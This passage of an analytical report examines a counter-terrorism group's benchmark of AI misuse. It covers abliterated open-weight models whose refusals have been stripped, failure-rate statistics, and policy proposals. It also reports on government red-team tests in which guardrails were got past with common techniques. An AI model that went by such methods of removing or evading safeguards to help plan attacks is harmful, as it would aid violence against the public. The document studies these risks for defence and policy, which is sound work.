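The result depends on the quality of the search, though, because a poor search makes any model look more helpful. If the search system ran on a model with guardrails, those guardrails might have blocked some searches, and the test would then overstate uplift. Ordinary public sources may also be the wrong baseline for a committed extremist, who can get manuals from people in private channels.

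The graders also compared only texts, so the benchmark does not directly measure how much AI helps people complete a task. A detailed answer may be no use to someone who lacks the skill to follow it, and a plain answer may help a lot if it corrects the one mistake that was stopping someone. To measure this uplift, researchers would have to give similar people the same safe stand-in task, let only some of them use AI, and compare their results.

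Hadley concedes in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* that "a determined person will eventually find most information". He thinks AI makes the search faster, easier and more complete, and that an AI that coaches someone is more dangerous than a manual. This is a better argument than the claim that AI reveals secret knowledge, but the pilot provides little evidence for it because it tested only single questions and answers, which involve no coaching.

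### Models without guardrails

Abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. The pilot included two abliterated models that third parties had made and anyone could download from mainstream sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

A second, larger run, which Tech Against Terrorism shared with CBS News in October 2026, gives a cleaner example. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, and the altered version answered them in detail. Because these are two versions of one model, the alteration is the obvious explanation for the fall. The result shows that even excellent guardrails on an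 open-weight model may offer no protection against a user who wants to remove them. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, however, so the result doesn't show that the altered model is an expert adviser.

The organisation also found more than 29,000 repositories (pages from which people can download model files) advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Other counts are much lower. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives just over 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 repositories. The counts were made at different times, but they probably differ mainly because a search for advertising language will catch more than a search for a few tags. People also repost the same altered model in different sizes and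 formats, so the 29,000 repositories contain far fewer distinct models. The count indicates how easy these models are to find, but it doesn't show who downloads them.

Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. Use on a private computer would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that these groups aren't using the models. But the former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed described using mainstream chatbots, and nothing public suggests that abliterated models have mattered nearly as much so far.

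### What "three in five" means

The October run covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, and three in five models failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails if it gives "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scores below 90 out of 100.

Some later reports garbled this. Anadolu Agency's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* applies "three in five" to models whose safeguards somebody had removed. The agency's English story, which The Express Tribune carried, instead agrees with CBS that the figure covers all the models tested, and adds that every abliterated model failed. As both stories drew on CBS, its wording is the one to follow. (Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, also reports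 60%, which his headline rounds up rather freely.)

The rule is strict, and a longer test makes it stricter. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fully answers 0.5% of mass-casualty requests. If the test contains 200 of them, the chance that the model fully answers at least one, and therefore fails, is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 50 requests, the chance is about 22%.

A pass-or-fail result puts a model that failed once in the same group as one that answered every request. The rule may still be right, because even one complete answer about killing large numbers of people could be too many, and an attacker can keep asking as persistently as a tester.

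The meaning of the overall failure rate also depends on how many of the models were abliterated, because every abliterated model failed. Suppose 78 of 130 models failed. If ten of the 130 were abliterated, 68 of the other 120 failed, or 57%. If 50 were abliterated, 28 of the other 80 failed, or 35%. The same overall rate could therefore reflect a problem with most models as their developers released them, or largely a problem with altered copies.

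The July and October figures also can't be compared to find a trend, because the July figure was the share of responses that gave uplift and the October figure was the share of models that failed. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model named in news reports of the October run, so those reports don't show how the leading models did.

### How the companies replied

According to The Express Tribune, Meta replied that it tests its models for safety and doesn't allow people to use them for harmful or illegal purposes. The original Llama's score of 97 supports the claim about safety testing. But the ban on harmful use doesn't address abliteration, because terms of use won't deter someone who has altered a private copy to plan an attack.

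Hugging Face said that it regularly moderates content that breaks its policies, but Stokel-Walker reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. The company also warned that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations could undermine open research, a concern that deserves some weight because safety researchers also study altered models.

After the separate chatbot test, Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models, according to Engadget. This can be a good response for a closed model, and testers can check it by running the same questions again. But old copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation even after the company fixes or replaces it.

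## What the organisation recommends and what influence it has had

Tech Against Terrorism's advice has changed along with its evidence. In 2023 its analysts were looking at propaganda, so it mostly wanted better ways to find and remove it. By 2026 it wanted AI companies to test their models for terrorist misuse and had begun to worry about what happens to a model once anyone can download it.

At a dinner that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted in November 2023, Hadley asked whether the excitement about generative AI was justified. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *The Global Governance of AI*, he said terrorists' use of it was not his organisation's particular concern at the time. He was more worried about some 300 websites run by al-Qaeda, Islamic State, Hamas, Hezbollah and others, which are very hard to take down.

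The proposals from that year were correspondingly modest. Tech Against Terrorism recommended that companies and governments share intelligence about how extremists were using the new tools, that AI developers test their models with counter-terrorism specialists, and that small platforms that couldn't afford their own moderation systems get AI-based ones. In its explainer, the organisation hoped that generative AI could recognise terrorist content by its meaning. That would help detect new propaganda, which hash-matching misses.

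Joint testing with developers has been slow to start. In August 2026, three years after Tech Against Terrorism first outlined its plan for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, Heath still described it as "planned". The benchmark serves some of the same purpose, but the organisation built it without the developers.

### What became of the Microsoft project

Tech Against Terrorism and Microsoft announced a project on AI moderation for small platforms just before the November 2023 summit of the Christchurch Call, an initiative of governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. Microsoft would get access to the verified material in the TCAP, Tech Against Terrorism's alert platform. The partners would use this material to assess and improve Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, which would flag suspicious text, images and video for a person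 to review.

They also planned to measure how often the tool flagged harmless content, how often it missed terrorist content, and whether it was biased. If it worked, smaller platforms and non-profits might get it through the TCAP. Tech Against Terrorism promised a briefing on the first findings in six months. (Microsoft was also one of the organisation's founding funders.)

No such briefing seems to have appeared. In a 2024 Tech Against Terrorism statement, Hadley already referred to "previous partnerships with Microsoft and Azure". His review of the year, in *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2024*, didn't mention the project. He described a different tool, a language model that his team had developed with support from Public Safety Canada. He wrote that it successfully identified and classified terrorist content for the TCAP's alerts, but he gave no accuracy figures. The Microsoft pilot may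 have helped the team develop its own model, or it may just have ended without result. There is no public evidence that the pilot improved Microsoft's service or that any small platform benefited.

The missing figures matter because terrorist content is rare, so false alarms can far outnumber correct ones here too. If one post in 10,000 is terrorist content and a tool judges 99% of posts correctly, it will flag about 100 harmless posts for every terrorist one. The tool would still greatly help a moderator, who could check about 100 posts instead of 10,000, but a platform that deleted everything it flagged would mostly delete harmless posts. Tech Against Terrorism Europe's *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, from an EU-funded project in which the organisation is a partner, gives a similar warning. Its researchers found that suitable training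 data was hard to compile and that algorithms lacked cultural sensitivity, and they feared that fully automated removal would harm marginalised groups and activists most.

### What it wants from developers, hosts and governments

The 2026 proposals for developers follow closely from the benchmark pilot. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to treat terrorist and violent extremist misuse as a separate safety category and test for it before release, rather than rely on general safety work to catch it. It also wants them to check whether a model's answer changes when the user claims a different purpose, and to train the model to refuse requests on less obvious subjects than bombs. Hadley adds that tests should score a model's willingness to help separately from the usefulness of its answers, because the two problems need different remedies. He wants international agreement on such testing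 within months, which seems optimistic.

Hadley's most distinctive proposal is that before releasing an open-weight model, the developer should try to remove its guardrails and publish the results. The developer could alter a copy, give the original and the copy the same harmful requests, and check whether the copy could still do ordinary work. If the copy answered the harmful requests and remained capable, the guardrails would offer little protection after release. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release that came with such a test.

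This looks like a good idea, and he thinks a competent team could settle the question for a leading model in a few weeks. But a failure would be more informative than a pass. If the developer can remove the guardrails, so can others, but even if it can't, somebody may find a better method a year later, when it is too late to recall the model.

Hadley also wants some responsibility to fall on the companies between the developer and the user. These include hosting sites and inference providers, which run models on their own computers and sell access to them. He thinks inference providers should make proportionate checks on customers who run altered models at scale. This could work for the largest models, since an attacker would probably have to rent computing power, but it wouldn't affect small models run on a laptop. Providers would also have to find out what their customers were running and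 perhaps why, even though privacy is one of the main reasons people choose open models.

Finally, Tech Against Terrorism recommends that governments treat the circulation of abliterated models as a major national-security concern, track it and plan for it. This is the vaguest of the proposals, and the organisation doesn't say what the plan should contain. Officials could count downloads from public sites fairly easily, but the count wouldn't show who had the models or what they did with them.

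### Why it opposes a ban on open models

Tech Against Terrorism wants controls on how models are tested and distributed, not a ban on open ones. Hadley values open models because they let states and institutions that will never build a leading model run one on their own infrastructure, under their own law. They can also be cheaper and more private. He would prefer developers to build refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would ruin the model's other abilities. He says no developer has convincingly demonstrated this in public.

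His position is less permissive than it sounds. He writes that when guardrails prove removable and the model is highly capable, the proportionate response "may be a controlled release or none". He also expects that the usual guardrails, a thin layer over a capable model, will probably always be removable. Together, these views would rule out ordinary publication for nearly all of the most capable open models, at least for now. He doesn't set a threshold for which models count as highly capable, so it is unclear how close this comes to a ban.

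A controlled release could mean that people use the model only through a service, or that the developer gives the files only to vetted users. Either would make things harder for some of the people who benefit most from open models. A researcher studying why a model's guardrails fail might need permission from the company she would be criticising. A clinic that wanted to keep patient records on its own computers might have to send them to a provider or do without the model. A small university can adapt an open model to a local language today, but unlike a large company, it might not have the staff or contacts to get through a vetting process.

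One country's rules also have a limited effect. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its very large model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. If one developer withholds a model and another publishes a similar one, researchers and small users lose access to the first, while an attacker can download the second.

### The argument over catastrophic risk

Hadley thinks these problems get little attention partly because a small set of philanthropic funders concentrate AI safety money on catastrophic and existential risks, especially the possibility that an AI system escapes human control. He accepts that this work is legitimate but considers such scenarios very improbable, whereas people already use AI for fraud, child sexual exploitation and radicalisation. He writes that each hour spent on a hypothesis is an hour not spent on "a harm that is already killing ...".

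*Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, similarly warns that the US government and AI industry could miss the much simpler ways AI might help terrorists if they fixate on engineered plagues and nuclear bombs.

However, an unlikely risk can still deserve funding. To take invented figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills ten million people means an average of 10,000 deaths a year, far more than the 70 or so in the incident tracker. Hadley would need to argue that the chance is much smaller than that, or that spending money to reduce it achieves little. He also gives no breakdown of the funding, and donors who stopped funding research on existential risk might not fund counter-terrorism instead.

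A better reply is that both kinds of risk involve the same models and often the same safeguards. Someone who removes a model's refusals removes them for questions about pathogens as well as questions about knives. Safeguards that still worked after a model was altered would help with both risks, and Hadley wants somebody to fund research into them.

The two fields also overlap more than he suggests. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from the Belfer Center at Harvard, points out that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, describes a meeting the group held in New York in September 2026, where UN officials, AI developers and counter-terrorism experts discussed radicalisation as well as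 weapons.

But shared safeguards don't necessarily cover every threat equally well. In the pilot, models were much better at refusing questions about explosives than about edged weapons. A filter trained to detect questions about viruses won't detect somebody planning a stabbing. So Hadley is probably right that ordinary terrorism needs its own tests, even if he is wrong to treat them as competing with work on larger dangers.

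### How other specialists would tackle the problem

Heath made three proposals in August 2026 for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), which published them as his own views rather than its own. He wants regular red teaming on terrorism, with results shared between companies, governments and specialists. He also wants a permanent channel for intelligence about terrorist misuse of AI, perhaps inside GIFCT, the industry body behind the shared hash database. Besides fingerprints of files, its members would exchange patterns of misuse and ways in which users had got around guardrails. And he wants units with permanent funding for this work at bodies such as the EU AI Office and the AI institutes of the United Kingdom and United States. (Heath runs a start-up that sells help of roughly this kind, so like Hadley he has an interest in the answer.)

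In October, *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) set out proposals for VOX-Pol, an academic network on online extremism, based on a larger report with the Christchurch Call Foundation. It too proposes that AI companies and social media platforms share warning signs. If a chatbot company closed the account of someone who had been asking about attacks, and the same person then posted threats on a video site, neither company would know about both on its own. But one company's mistake could put a novelist or a researcher under suspicion at several companies, so they would need strict rules about what they share.

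All three sets of proposals include testing specifically for terrorism or violent extremism, but Czerwinsky and Macdonald doubt that one general category is enough. They argue that jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and people drawn to violence for nihilistic reasons use the same AI tool in different ways, with different risks. Much AI-made extremist material also contains no well-known slogan or open call to violence, so it falls below the threshold at which companies act. This criticism suggests that Tech Against Terrorism's taxonomy, which details what people might ask a model to do, should also detail who is asking and what language and imagery they use.

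Tech Against Terrorism has thought harder about altered models. Heath's three proposals do not deal with them, and a channel between companies can't pick up signals from a model running on a private computer.

### Citation, access and adoption

People cite Tech Against Terrorism and powerful people listen to it, but it is much harder to show that anyone has changed a law or an AI model as a result.

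The Middle East Institute published Wells's study, which drew on the 2023 briefing, only four months after the briefing came out. More than two years later, ADF (2026) presented the six categories of possible misuse to readers interested in African security. Heath treated the benchmark as the first to focus specifically on terrorism. These citations are decent evidence that the organisation has shaped how specialists describe the problem, but the magazine's use of the categories doesn't show that anyone has acted on them.

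There is also good evidence that Tech Against Terrorism has access to political leaders and international bodies. Hadley was able to put his views to the French president in 2023, and the organisation launched its benchmark at the United Nations in New York during Counter-Terrorism Week in July 2026. But launching the benchmark there does not mean the UN endorsed it, and some of the attention the organisation received was unrelated to AI. Participants at a G7 meeting in Japan in December 2023, for example, cited it for its work with online platforms.

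The available evidence does not show whether the recommendations have been adopted. According to CREST, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation has considered seven categories of terrorist harm from generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism had published six categories earlier, but the similarity does not show that it influenced the reviewer, since anyone considering the technology would probably list propaganda and translation. Even an explicit credit would show only that the reviewer had read the briefing, and he advises on the law rather than making it.

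The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, still a proposal when Heath wrote in August 2026, would have US intelligence and homeland-security officials report to Congress on the threat every year for six years. It is fairly close to what Tech Against Terrorism wants from governments, but it would put no duties on developers, and there is no public evidence that the organisation inspired it.

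The benchmark's influence is easier to rule out for the executive order of 2 June 2026, which came a month before the benchmark was published. In the order, the White House told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. The classified tests concern hacking rather than terrorism. In Europe, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act covers chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Heath found no separate category for terrorism in the code or in the main US government framework for AI risk.

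The benchmark also did not prompt the US government's own test of chatbots. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* in November 2026, but its investigators had done the testing that spring. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the study, according to ABC News. The investigators got a feasible attack plan from each of four leading chatbots in under 12 hours. The guardrails reacted every time, but the investigators always got past them with common techniques.

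The study included only one test per chatbot, so it gives little indication of how often this would work. It does support Tech Against Terrorism's warning that single questions understate the risk. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards. If those improvements were a response to anything, it would be to GAO or to the companies' own testing.

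OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents they publish with their models, mention extremism without defining it, and Heath doesn't trace its inclusion to Tech Against Terrorism. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already existed in June 2026, when the US government temporarily put export controls on them, so a benchmark published in July is unlikely to explain why Anthropic tested them for extremism. Private advice from Tech Against Terrorism might explain it, since the organisation works with many companies, and they don't have to say whose suggestions they follow. The clearest public sign of influence would be a system card that reports results on the CT-AI Benchmark, or on tests a developer built from its taxonomy.
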